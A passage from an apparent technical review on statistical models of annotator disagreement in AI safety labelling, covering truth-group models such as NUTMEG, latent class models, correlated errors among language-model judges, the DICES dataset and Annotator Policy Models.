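group size ≈ worker's reliability × task's clarity

To estimate the size of a worker's group, the model uses the distance between two workers' answers to calculate the probability that they belong to the same group, and sums these probabilities over all the other workers. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, then finds the reliabilities and clarities that best fit the group sizes.

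The data came from 402 online workers, who each completed nine tasks. In three tasks, they picked out the pictures that contained sky, a building or a computer from a set of twelve. In four, they counted objects, and in two, they chose the most beautiful pictures. The clearest task was counting five people (clarity 69.4), and the least clear was counting apples half hidden in a tree (10.2). A worker with a reliability of 5 would therefore belong to a group of about 347 when counting the people and about 51 when counting the apples.

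Some of the groups had evidently understood the question differently. Many workers did not count the view into space from the Moon as "sky". One picture contained 65 small drawings of human figures. Most workers tried to count them, but a minority answered 0, presumably because they did not count a drawing of a person as a person. Both answers are easy to defend, yet this picture had a clarity of only 13.9, barely above the beauty tasks.

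Tian and Zhu's model always ranks the workers who answered 65 above those who answered 0, because the first group is larger. Tian and Zhu present this as an advantage, because a competing method sometimes ranked the smaller group higher, depending on the method's starting point. Favouring the larger group helps when there is one correct answer, but when a tag has more than one meaning, it gives a smaller group lower reliability just for being small.

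The method also needs tasks with many possible answers. A single choice between "safe" and "unsafe" can divide annotators into only two groups, even if they have many different reasons for their choices. Tian and Zhu suggest combining several questions into one task, as they did with the sets of twelve pictures. For safety labels, a team could treat an annotator's tags on a dozen related conversations as one answer.

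Kairam and Heer (2016), in *Parting Crowds*, looked for groups of annotators that persist across a dataset. Workers marked the entities mentioned in Wikipedia articles and tweets, and an automated method clustered the workers by their response patterns. Kairam and Heer describe the clusters' interpretations as divergent but valid. They also plotted the experts' labels among the workers', and no single cluster surrounded the experts' labels in either dataset. A gold label may therefore express a standard that no group of annotators shares, and scoring annotators against it would then penalise every group.

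### NUTMEG

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE, the model of honest labelling and spamming, to allow each group of annotators its own right tag for an item. The team must supply each annotator's group. The model first draws a right tag for every item and group, with all tags equally likely. Annotators then label as in MACE, except that an annotator who is not spamming gives their own group's right tag. In NUTMEG, an annotator's competence is the probability that they are not spamming.

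NUTMEG treats the right tags as independent across groups and gives every annotator separate parameters, so its likelihood is a product with one factor per group. Fitting it therefore amounts to fitting MACE separately to each group's labels, except on items that a group never labelled. For such an item, NUTMEG averages its estimates for that group over items on which the other groups had the same estimated tags.

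This independence is a drawback when groups mostly agree. In the invented dataset, a conversation with a harmful reply is always harmful, so the reply-sense group's labels contain information about the correct tags under the other group's standard. A latent class model can use that information by estimating how often each combination of correct tags occurs.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible tags and received five labels, so an annotator labelled about 17 items on average. They varied the share of items on which the groups' truths differed, from 0 to 100%, and the average rate of spamming, from 0 to 25%. They compared NUTMEG with a majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two other models that assume a single truth.

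All the methods recovered the majority's truth well. As the groups disagreed on more items, the single-truth methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's truth, while NUTMEG remained accurate. NUTMEG's accuracy was lower for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as spamming rose from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot.

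NUTMEG also estimated annotators' competence more accurately than MACE (an average correlation with the true values of 0.81, compared with 0.58). However, the simulation favours NUTMEG, because the data followed NUTMEG's assumptions exactly and NUTMEG, unlike MACE, was given each annotator's group.

Small groups require many more labels per item. In a second simulation, with 10% spamming and disagreement on 20% of items, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy for a group of 45 annotators (30% of the total) with five labels per item. For a group of 15 (10%), it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. Five labels per item with a 30% group and 15 with a 10% group both give an average of 1.5 labels per item from the small group, which suggests that the majority's labels hardly help. A team would do better to assign more work to the small group than to buy more labels from everyone.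 With three randomly assigned labels per item, about a third of the items would have no label from a group that makes up 30% of annotators.

The last experiment tested whether NUTMEG's labels are useful for training classifiers. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known gender, age, race and education rated texts from 1 to 5 for politeness and offensiveness. They reduced the ratings to two tags and ran NUTMEG separately for each of the four characteristics. They then trained language models on the resulting labels, with a separate output for each group, such as men and women. For comparison, they trained models on the majority vote, on MACE's labels, and on every annotator's labels without aggregation. They scored each model by how far its predicted probabilities were from each group's labels in the test set, whose annotators had not contributed to the training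 data.

For politeness, the models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest to the groups' real labels. Better labels may not explain all of this advantage, because the models trained on the majority vote and on MACE's labels had only one output for everybody. A comparison with a model that had a separate output for each group, trained on that group's own majority vote, would have isolated NUTMEG's contribution.

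For offensiveness, no two methods differed significantly. Ivey and colleagues conclude that the demographic groups did not differ systematically on this task. But when they read the texts, they found that annotators could easily apply different standards. Some may call an encouraging message offensive because it contains swearing, and others may excuse an unkind one because it seems sarcastic. These look like different senses of "offensive", which people of any age or gender might use.

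### Known groups and inferred groups

Demographic groups are convenient because a team can record them before labelling starts, and the groups sometimes apply different standards. Ivey and colleagues cite evidence that conservative annotators are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, but they also note that demographics explain little of the variation in some datasets.

NUTMEG can miss a real difference between demographic groups, because it detects only differences that change a group's consensus. Suppose ten women and ten men label the invented dataset, and three women and one man use the conversation sense. The women tag 32% of disputed conversations "unsafe" and the men 14%. But most people in each group use the reply sense, so NUTMEG would give "safe" as the right tag for both groups and treat the four conversation-sense annotators as partial spammers.

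The alternative is to infer groups from how people label. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, trained neural networks to predict each annotator's label for each text without demographic information. They then clustered the networks' internal representations of each annotator-text pair, and checked who was in each cluster only afterwards. For a dataset in which 784 people judged whether news sentences were politically biased, the best configuration produced 19 clusters. Seven had a political make-up clearly different from the dataset's and four a different educational make-up, but most clusters did not match a recognisable population.

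Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, inferred groups of annotators for a task closer to safety labelling. Ten annotators with minimal training each judged whether 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist. The strictest tagged 1,575 comments as racist, and the most lenient tagged 379. The ten unanimously judged only 5.2% of the comments racist and 23.8% not racist.

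Their model is a version of item response theory with several scales of severity, and it assigns each annotator to exactly one scale. The probability that annotator j tags comment i as racist is

P(racist) = Φ(λ_j × θ_i − γ_j)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. θ_i is the comment's severity on the annotator's scale, λ_j is how strongly the annotator responds to it, and γ_j is the annotator's threshold. The model estimates the number of scales from the data. It found two, one shared by six annotators and the other by four, with a correlation of 0.60 between them.

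The two groups differed in which comments they considered more racist. They tended to disagree about opinionated comments on political news and to agree about crude insults and neutral reports. Strictness alone does not explain the split, since both groups included strict and lenient annotators, with thresholds from −0.09 to 2.03 in the group of six and from −0.12 to 1.68 in the group of four. Demographic information would not have separated the groups either, because the annotators had similar backgrounds.

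Two senses of "racist" would produce this kind of pattern, but the researchers did not ask the annotators what they meant. Inferred groups always need some outside check, because an algorithm that sorts people by agreement will find groups whose members agree. The answers about contagion provided such a check for the remedies data, and the workers' written explanations provided one for the study of shoes and scenes. Only the model's fit and the researchers' reading of the vocabulary support the groups inferred among the ten annotators.

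### An annotator who switches senses

Most truth-group models assume that each annotator belongs to one group throughout. Suppose Fay labels the invented dataset and uses the reply sense for a random 60% of conversations and the conversation sense for the rest, with the usual 5% chance of a slip. She would tag a disputed conversation "unsafe" with probability

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.41

If a truth-group model placed her with the reply-sense annotators, it would estimate that she wrongly flags 18.5% of conversations with safe replies. She would look like a careless member of that group, although in each conversation she applies one of the two senses as accurately as anyone else.

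A latent class model without the restriction can describe Fay's tags exactly. Her confusion matrix shows that she tags 5% of harmless conversations, 41% of disputed ones and 95% of harmful replies "unsafe". Splitting items into classes is therefore more flexible than splitting annotators into groups when people do not keep to one standard. But the 41% would be the same if Fay had no view about disputed conversations and guessed, so her matrix does not show that she was switching between standards.

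Fay may also be switching between the two senses according to a rule. If she uses the conversation sense whenever the request concerns violence and the reply sense otherwise, she has a consistent third standard. Three or more annotators with that standard could form their own truth group, but the model cannot distinguish it from noise when Fay is the only one using it. If she instead changed her mind halfway through the job, the team could treat the two halves of her work as coming from two annotators.

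Asking Fay to relabel some disputed conversations, once she has had time to forget them, would help to distinguish these cases. She should repeat her earlier tag about 90% of the time if she follows a rule, but only about 52% of the time, the same as if she were guessing, if she switches at random. In the second case, the team would have to ask her how she had decided.

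## When label data cannot settle the explanation

Suppose that a two-class model fits a safety dataset well and gives every annotator a small error rate. It is natural to conclude that the "unsafe" class contains the unsafe conversations and that the error rates measure the annotators' mistakes. Besides the good fit, this conclusion needs three premises:

1. No rival model fits the tags about as well while giving different error rates.
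2. The conversations in the "unsafe" class have the property that the team meant by "unsafe".
3. The same annotators labelled enough of the same conversations for a bad fit to show.

The first two can fail without leaving a trace in the tags, and the third often fails because of how teams divide the work.

### Errors that annotators share

The Dawid-Skene model attributes all agreement beyond chance to the latent class. When annotators make the same mistakes, the model treats some of those mistakes as correct labels and underestimates the annotators' error rates. Walter and Irwig thought this likely among doctors, because those with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients.

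A model can allow for shared errors, but the modeller has to choose a form for them. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined several forms for medical tests. In one, each patient has a hidden characteristic, such as disease severity, that makes every test more or less likely to be positive. In another, every test is correct for some clear-cut patients, and errors can occur only for the rest. Albert and Dodd found that these models could fit the same results about equally well and still give different error rates. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, report that the two forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

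More data may not show which explanation is right. Suppose that 20% of conversations are openly unsafe and another 10% are unsafe but in coded language that no annotator understands. Each annotator tags 95% of the openly unsafe conversations "unsafe", but only 5% of the coded ones and 5% of the safe ones. A two-class model fits these tags perfectly, however many annotators and conversations there are. It estimates that 20% of conversations are unsafe and that each annotator misses 5% of them. Actually, 30% are unsafe, and each annotator misses (20 × 5% + 10 × 95%) / 30 = 35% of them.

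Shared errors also distort the estimates for annotators who do not share them. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated groups of 500 people, half of them infected, who each took five tests. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected people. The fifth, a culture test, made its errors independently and wrongly flagged only about 1% of healthy people. A model that assumed conditional independence underestimated the culture test's specificity, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8.3% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 96.9% for a model that allowed for dependence between tests among the infected. The culture test had found infections that the blood tests missed together, and the simpler model counted many of these as false alarms. It would likewise underestimate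 the specificity of an annotator who understood the coded language when the others missed it.

Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed the results of five tests for the bacterial disease melioidosis in 320 patients in Thailand. The culture test's estimated sensitivity ranged from 60% to 74% across models that allowed different kinds of dependence between the tests.

### When the model flatters annotators

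Spencer's *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (2008) extends a result that Uebersax published in 1988. In the simplest case, the true error rates are at least as high as the model's estimates if annotators do no worse than chance at telling the latent classes apart and if, once we know an item's latent class, its true class has no further effect on the tags. In the coded-language example, annotators miss 5% of the unsafe conversations that the model places in its unsafe class and 95% of those that it places in its safe class. The true miss rate is a weighted average of the two, so it cannot be below 5%.

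Spencer gives the example of three hearing tests on 666 people whose true condition was known:

| Hearing test | False alarms, estimated by the model | False alarms, true rate | Cases missed, estimated by the model | Cases missed, true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

Another of Spencer's examples is closer to labelling. In a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three questions about whether they had ever received a D or an F. The model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of those who had, but the figure was 26.2% according to the university's records. Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade, or wanted to hide it, probably left it out of all three answers, and the model did not detect these shared errors. The second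 question asked about an "unsatisfactory or failing grade", and presumably some people did not count a D. The model's estimates did reflect this difference in meaning, with a miss rate of 45.1% for the second question (59.0% according to the records).

Spencer's second condition can fail, for example when labels have more than one meaning. In the invented dataset, when seven annotators use the reply sense and three use the conversation sense, the model's "unsafe" class follows harmful replies. Suppose the team wanted the conversation sense. The model then understates the majority's miss rate, estimating that reply-sense annotators miss 5% of unsafe conversations when they really miss 59%. But it overstates the minority's false alarm rate, giving conversation-sense annotators 39% when their true rate is 5%. The minimum does not apply to these annotators, because even within the model's safe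 class their tags depend on whether the request was harmful.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A team might hope that language models from different companies would make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another for 1,000 pairs, each of which 100 people had already labelled. Kohli took the people's majority label as correct and converted the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

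effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 models and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the prediction for independent models with the same error rates was about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one predicted under independence.

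Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the answer counted as correct was only the most popular one. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth roughly twice as many votes as the models. That estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it would not reveal groups of people who share a standard.

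Newer and more accurate models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

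An extreme case shows what this does to a Dawid-Skene fit. Three language models always give the same tag as one another and tag 80% of conversations correctly. Two people each tag 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Half of the conversations are unsafe. The best-fitting "unsafe" class is the set of conversations that the language models tag "unsafe", because this explains their perfect agreement. The fit therefore estimates that the language models are 100% accurate. Each person's estimated accuracy is the rate at which they agree with the models, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, so the fit ranks the models above the people even though the people are more accurate.

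Real models are less alike, and Dawid-Skene lost little accuracy relative to the majority vote in Kohli's data. It was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, compared with 72.0% for the vote. On a task of choosing the likelier explanation of a story, it did slightly better than the vote (89.5% against 88.7%). Neither method came near the accuracy that independent models would have had.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence directly. Let J_j be 1 if annotator j says "unsafe" and 0 otherwise. The log-odds that the item is unsafe are then

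b₀ + Σ_j a_j × J_j + Σ_{j<k} b_jk × J_j × J_k

Under conditional independence, every b_jk is zero and the formula is a weighted vote. The pair terms matter when annotators' labels are more strongly correlated in one class than in the other. Suppose annotators often disagree on safe items but are nearly unanimous on unsafe ones, and occasionally that near-unanimous label is "safe". A near-unanimous "safe" then suggests that the item is unsafe. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such cases a method that assumes independence can keep making errors no matter how many annotators there are, even if each is better than chance.

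In one study, six language models labelled 4,000 online comments, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had said so. A statistical model with terms for the dependence between pairs of language models was right on 79% of comments, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 69% for a simple majority vote. This is good evidence that modelling dependence improves safety labels. But the pair terms only show that two language models' labels are correlated, which could equally be because they make the same mistakes or because they understand "toxic" in the same way.

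### A misreading that everyone shares

Disagreement can reveal a second sense only if at least one annotator uses it. Suppose all ten annotators of the invented dataset use the conversation sense, although their instructions were to judge the reply. A two-class model fits perfectly and estimates a sensitivity and specificity of 95% for every annotator. But the "unsafe" class contains 50% of the conversations, while only 20% have a harmful reply, and every annotator wrongly flags 39% of the conversations whose replies are safe.

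Spencer divides the error in an estimated error rate into three parts:

estimate − true rate = sampling error + model error + invalidity

Invalidity is the error rate measured against the latent class minus the error rate measured against the intended property. For false alarms, it is 5% − 39% = −34 percentage points here. More tags reduce the sampling error, and a better model may reduce the model error, but neither affects the invalidity. Extra annotators who misread the instructions in the same way would only make the model more confident.

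This risk seems greater for language models, since a team usually gives them all the same prompt and their errors are correlated anyway. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

### Too few conversations in common

Dependence and differences in sense show up in how particular annotators agree, so those annotators must have labelled the same items. If n items each get m tags from a pool of N annotators, and the work is spread evenly, the average number of items that two annotators have in common is

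n × m(m − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If 200 annotators tag 10,000 conversations, with three annotators per conversation, any two annotators have an average of about 1.5 conversations in common. Fewer than one in a hundred groups of three annotators have any conversation in common.

A Dawid-Skene model can still produce a confusion matrix for every annotator, because it compares each one with all of their colleagues combined. Each matrix is based on about 150 tags and may look normal. But with so little overlap between annotators, the data are hardly more informative than vote counts, which cannot distinguish annotators who use a label in two senses from annotators who are guessing. Methods that link annotators through third parties, as in the study of shoes and scenes, can recover some of the missing information.

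Another way to save money is to send only the flagged conversations to a second annotator, and only those flagged again to a third. Walter and Irwig note that each new annotator adds two unknown error rates but only one new data point, the share of conversations that the annotator flags. The unknowns therefore always outnumber the data. Using the same annotator at every stage would leave three unknowns in total. Three stages would provide just enough data to estimate them, but only if the annotator's error rates stay constant and each new look is independent of the last. Walter and Irwig consider such sequences reasonable for routine work but inadequate for measuring accuracy in the first place.

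### Reading the items to name a class

Even with plenty of overlap between annotators and no shared errors, the model returns classes without descriptions. Spencer gives an example from criminal trials, where a latent class model can estimate how often juries reach the wrong verdict. Suppose that a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it. The correct verdict is guilty by the facts but not guilty by the rules of evidence. A model fitted to 271 American trials estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants in the class they should have acquitted, but the verdicts do not show whether the facts or the rules of evidence define that class.

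When all ten annotators misread the instructions, 60% of the conversations in the "unsafe" class are requests that were refused or otherwise handled safely, so reading ten conversations from that class would almost certainly reveal the problem. If an unintended kind of conversation makes up only 5% of a class, a reader needs to read 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of that kind.

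However, the readers may share the annotators' misreading. A reader who also uses the conversation sense will find nothing odd in the class. It is therefore safer to ask readers narrower questions, such as whether the request is harmful and whether the reply is harmful, and then compare their answers with the classes.

### Gold labels for part of the data

After their 2004 warning, Albert and Dodd studied the case where some items have gold labels. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, even a small percentage of gold labels made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence between tests.

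Koukounari and colleagues found a more qualified benefit from gold labels in simulations of five tests with different error rates. The hardest case had 250 people, an 8% infection rate, and tests that shared errors. Without gold labels, the average error in the estimated sensitivities ranged from −40 to +20 percentage points. Gold labels for 20% of the people reduced the error to at most 10 points. With 1,000 people, the remaining errors were potentially negligible. Having no gold labels harmed the sensitivity estimates much more than choosing the wrong model did. Unsafe conversations are often rare too, so a safety team with a small dataset should probably expect results closer to the hardest case.

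These simulations assumed that the gold labels were always right. In simulations by Keddie and colleagues, when a model treated the imperfect culture test as a gold standard, none of its 95% intervals contained the true specificity of any test. Assuming conditional independence did much less harm, even when the assumption was false. Gold labels for safety must also use the intended sense of the label, because experts who misread "unsafe" as the annotators did would confirm the misreading.

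A team should also reserve some gold labels for items on which all annotators agreed. Many teams ask an expert only about items on which annotators disagreed, as the SalamahBench team did with its referee. That would miss most of the unsafe conversations in coded language, because annotators usually agree that those conversations are safe. In that example, 12.5% of the model's "safe" class is unsafe, so an expert who understood the code would find about five unsafe conversations in a random 40 from that class.

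### Repeated labels and common blocks

Relabelling could show whether Fay switches senses at random, and it also helps to separate slips from habits. Suppose one of the three conversation-sense annotators, whose estimated false alarm rate is 39%, relabels the conversations behind those false alarms. If the original flags were random slips, the annotator should flag about 39% of these conversations again. The annotator will instead flag about 88%, because most of the conversations are harmful requests with safe replies.

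An annotator who gives mostly the same labels when shown the same items again has a stable habit, but the habit could come from reading the label in a different sense or from a recurring mistake, such as misunderstanding a slang word. Repetition is much less informative for language models. Kohli ran the main tests at temperature zero, as did Balasubramanian's team, so a second run would mostly have reproduced the first.

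The remedy for sparse overlap is a common block, a set of items that every annotator labels. In the project with 200 annotators and 30,000 tags, each annotator could use 50 of their 150 tags on the same 50 conversations. The project would then cover about 6,700 conversations instead of 10,000, but every pair of annotators would share at least 50 instead of an average of 1.5. In the invented dataset, same-sense and cross-sense pairs differ in agreement by about 24 percentage points, and with 50 shared conversations the standard error for a cross-sense pair is about 7 points. A team could also use the block to fit a three-class model, since the block would easily satisfy Kruskal's condition if enough annotators used each sense. Gold labels for the same 50 conversations would let the team check for shared errors, which it cannot detect from overlap alone.

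### Checks on pairwise agreement

After fitting a model, a team can compare the agreement the model predicts for each pair of annotators with the agreement in the data. Many researchers have used such checks to find out which medical tests share errors. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, of which only the first two shared errors, under 504 combinations of settings and fitted a model that assumed conditional independence.

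The most sensitive check found some misfit in 74.3% of the datasets, but it usually flagged the wrong tests. It flagged the two tests that shared errors 12.1% of the time and the two that did not 64.9% of the time. This happens because the model tends to fit the highest agreement first, which makes it fit other pairs less well. In one typical setting, the model predicted 86% agreement for the tests that shared errors, which agreed on 87% of people, but 79% for the other two, which agreed on 82%.

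The same thing happens with the three identical language models and the two people. The fitted model correctly predicts that the language models always agree, but it predicts that the two people will agree on about 62% of conversations, when they agree on 82%. A team that trusted the check would conclude that the people had been copying each other.

Okkaoglu and colleagues advise using knowledge of how the tests work alongside such checks. For human annotators, a team may know who trained together or who discussed difficult cases. For language models, coming from the same company is only weak evidence of correlated errors. In Kohli's main test, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between other models, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies.

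## What labellers mean by "harmful" and by "refusal"

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a public safety dataset called "Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety". In one part of it, DICES-350, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot, which produced 43,050 ratings. The common block therefore covers all 350 conversations.

### A dataset in which everyone rates everything

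The conversations have at most five turns, and the people who wrote the user's side tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters saw the whole conversation with the chatbot's last reply highlighted. They answered 16 safety questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the rater's overall tag "unsafe". After removing 19 raters for poor work, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 raters and 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

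The overall tag therefore combines many conditions. Two raters can both tag a reply "unsafe" when one objects to a false medical claim and the other to praise for a celebrity. Mistakes also add up across the questions. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of them, and these mistakes are independent, about 15% of harmless replies will be tagged "unsafe". The dataset includes the answers to the separate questions, so a researcher can look up which condition led a rater to the tag.

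This design suits annotator models well because all 104 raters rated the same 350 conversations, which gives 5,356 pairs of raters to compare. With that much overlap, the standard error of a cross-sense pair's agreement in the invented dataset would be about 2.5 percentage points, about a tenth of the 24-point gap between same-sense and cross-sense pairs. A rater also can't look careless because of being given an unusually hard batch.

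The drawback is that the dataset has few conversations. A type that makes up 5% of them has only 17 or 18 examples, so an estimate of how often one rater tags that type "unsafe" could have a standard error of 12 percentage points.

Removing raters may also have removed some minority senses of "unsafe". *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analysed DICES-350 and a larger companion set, describes how the team chose whom to exclude. The team first flagged raters who repeatedly gave the same answer, worked unusually fast or slowly, or disagreed with the others unusually often, and then inspected their answers by hand. A rater who consistently applied an uncommon sense of "unsafe" would be flagged for disagreement, and kept only if the person inspecting the answers recognised the pattern.

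Each conversation also has a gold label, which one safety expert chose and five others checked. The crowd's majority differed from it on 34% of conversations, usually because the experts were stricter. On 30% of all conversations, the gold label was "unsafe" and the majority's was "safe", and on 4% it was the reverse. The experts' strictness is surprising, because a single "yes" is enough to make a rater's tag "unsafe". A two-class Dawid-Skene model fitted to the raters' tags would probably follow the crowd and so count many of the experts' "unsafe" labels as false alarms.

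### Learning an annotator's rules from the text

Tags can show that two annotators differ consistently, but not what each is reacting to. Oesterling and colleagues try to identify what each annotator reacts to with Annotator Policy Models, which use human-readable rules to predict each annotator's tags from the content of the items.

Oesterling and colleagues first listed the concepts that a text may contain. They asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to pick out the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public dataset of requests and replies. They then removed near-duplicates and merged related entries, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. An embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, marks the concepts present in each text, about ten on average. The concepts are factual, such as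 whether a text mentions a weapon. The model of each annotator determines whether the mention counts as harmful for that annotator.

Next, they fit a separate model to each annotator's tags. One version is a logistic regression without negative weights:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + Σ_c w_c × x_c)))

Here x_c is 1 if the text contains concept c and 0 otherwise, and w_c is how strongly the concept pushes this annotator towards "unsafe". If b is −3, "explosives" has a weight of 2 and "step-by-step instructions" has a weight of 2.5, the annotator has a 5% chance of flagging a text with neither concept, a 27% chance if it only mentions explosives, and an 82% chance if it contains both. The other version is a list of rules, each naming one or more concepts. It predicts "unsafe" if a text contains every concept in at least one rule.

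Both versions treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it, and no concept can make a text safer. This keeps the rules short and sensible, but they can't represent an annotator who excuses an insult when a teacher quotes it unless someone adds a concept such as "insult aimed at a person".

Oesterling and colleagues first tried the method on five language models that labelled replies in BeaverTails (the part about drugs and weapons) and in WildGuardMix, another public safety dataset. These are the results for the rule lists on new texts:

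| Annotator | BeaverTails: tags predicted correctly | BeaverTails: "unsafe" tags predicted | WildGuardMix: tags predicted correctly | WildGuardMix: "unsafe" tags predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2 7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Dataset's own labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

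The paper's summary reports accuracy above 80%, which is true for only some of these annotators. On WildGuardMix, the rules missed between 38% and 52% of the replies that the language models had tagged "unsafe". The rules describe much of what each annotator does, but a team should not treat them as complete.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the method would find a difference they had created. They told GPT-4o to label replies once as an annotator who considers weapons safe and once as one who considers drugs safe. They then fitted a model to each set of labels and compared the concepts used. The concepts that appeared only for the first annotator all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only for the second all concerned weapons.

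This is a clear success, but the planted difference was easy to find because the concept list had many entries about drugs and weapons. The two senses in the invented dataset would be harder to find. If a user asks how to break into an email account, the text contains the concept "hacking" whether the chatbot refuses or explains how, so a list of topics alone could not distinguish the reply sense from the conversation sense. The list would also need concepts for who did what, such as "user: asks for harmful help" and "model: gives harmful help".

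In the third test, GPT-4o edited each text that an annotator had called unsafe. Using the concepts in the text and the annotator's fitted model, it made small changes meant to turn the model's prediction to "safe". If the fitted model is right about what matters, the annotator should then change its tag too. Oesterling and colleagues found that the tag changed for most of the edited texts. Rule lists were the better match for the two GPT annotators, and weighted concepts were better for the three Qwen annotators.

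Typical edits replaced a dangerous object with a harmless one, deleted the name of a chemical or made instructions vaguer. Sometimes GPT-4o only added a note that the text was fictional. The annotators themselves reacted to the changes, which is good evidence that the models capture more than coincidences. However, an editor instructed to make a text look safe may also do so in ways unrelated to the concepts it was given. A comparison with edits to unrelated concepts would have shown how much of the effect this explains.

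Unlike a Dawid-Skene model, an Annotator Policy Model is fitted to each annotator separately and has no latent classes, confusion matrices or estimate of the correct tag. Its advantage is that it uses the content of the items, so its rules could distinguish refused requests from harmless advice about drugs even if annotators tagged both the same way. But when the rules fail to predict a tag, the annotator may have made a mistake or the list of concepts may be incomplete, and the model provides no way to tell which.

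The two approaches could therefore work together. A latent class model could find a group of conversations on which raters split consistently, and the concepts could then describe what those conversations have in common. Ivey and colleagues have already fitted models with several truths to a related tag, offensiveness, and Cucco and colleagues have done the same for racism. Homan and colleagues cited Dawid and Skene only as related work and analysed DICES with a different kind of model.

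### Three readings of "unsafe"

For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues made a new list of concepts, including some about the user's and the chatbot's behaviour, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They learned a rule list for each rater and another from the experts' gold labels, then looked for rules that were in a rater's list but not in the experts'. They describe three patterns, each with an example that the experts had labelled safe.

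Some raters judged the whole conversation and tagged it "unsafe" because of what the user had said. Oesterling and colleagues call this a misunderstanding, since the raters were supposed to assess only the last reply. But the wording of the questions may have encouraged it. As Aroyo and colleagues describe them, most of the questions were about whether "the conversation" contains something harmful.

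Other raters objected when the chatbot deflected, for instance by changing the subject when a user said something hateful. They seem to have expected it to refuse or to correct the user, and to have taken silence as acceptance. The third group objected to follow-up questions. The chatbot in DICES often gives friendly, non-committal answers and asks the user to say more. Some raters thought these questions would draw the user further into a harmful topic.

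Raters who use either of the last two readings are judging the reply, so telling them to ignore the user's words would not change their tags. All three readings can also produce the same tag. Suppose a user makes a racist remark and the chatbot asks what the user means. One rater may tag this "unsafe" because of the remark, another because the chatbot did not object, and a third because the chatbot invited more. An annotator model could not distinguish these raters unless the data also contained conversations that separate their reasons, such as one in which the chatbot firmly rejects a racist remark.

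Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES in which the label can depend on whether the rater considers the user's message. A user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 tagged this unsafe, 35 tagged it safe and the rest were unsure. Someone who read only the reply would see nothing wrong with it, but someone who read it as an answer to the user would see the chatbot cheering on a racist murder, or a joke about one. Neither reader has made a mistake, and the second is still judging the reply, with the user's message as context.

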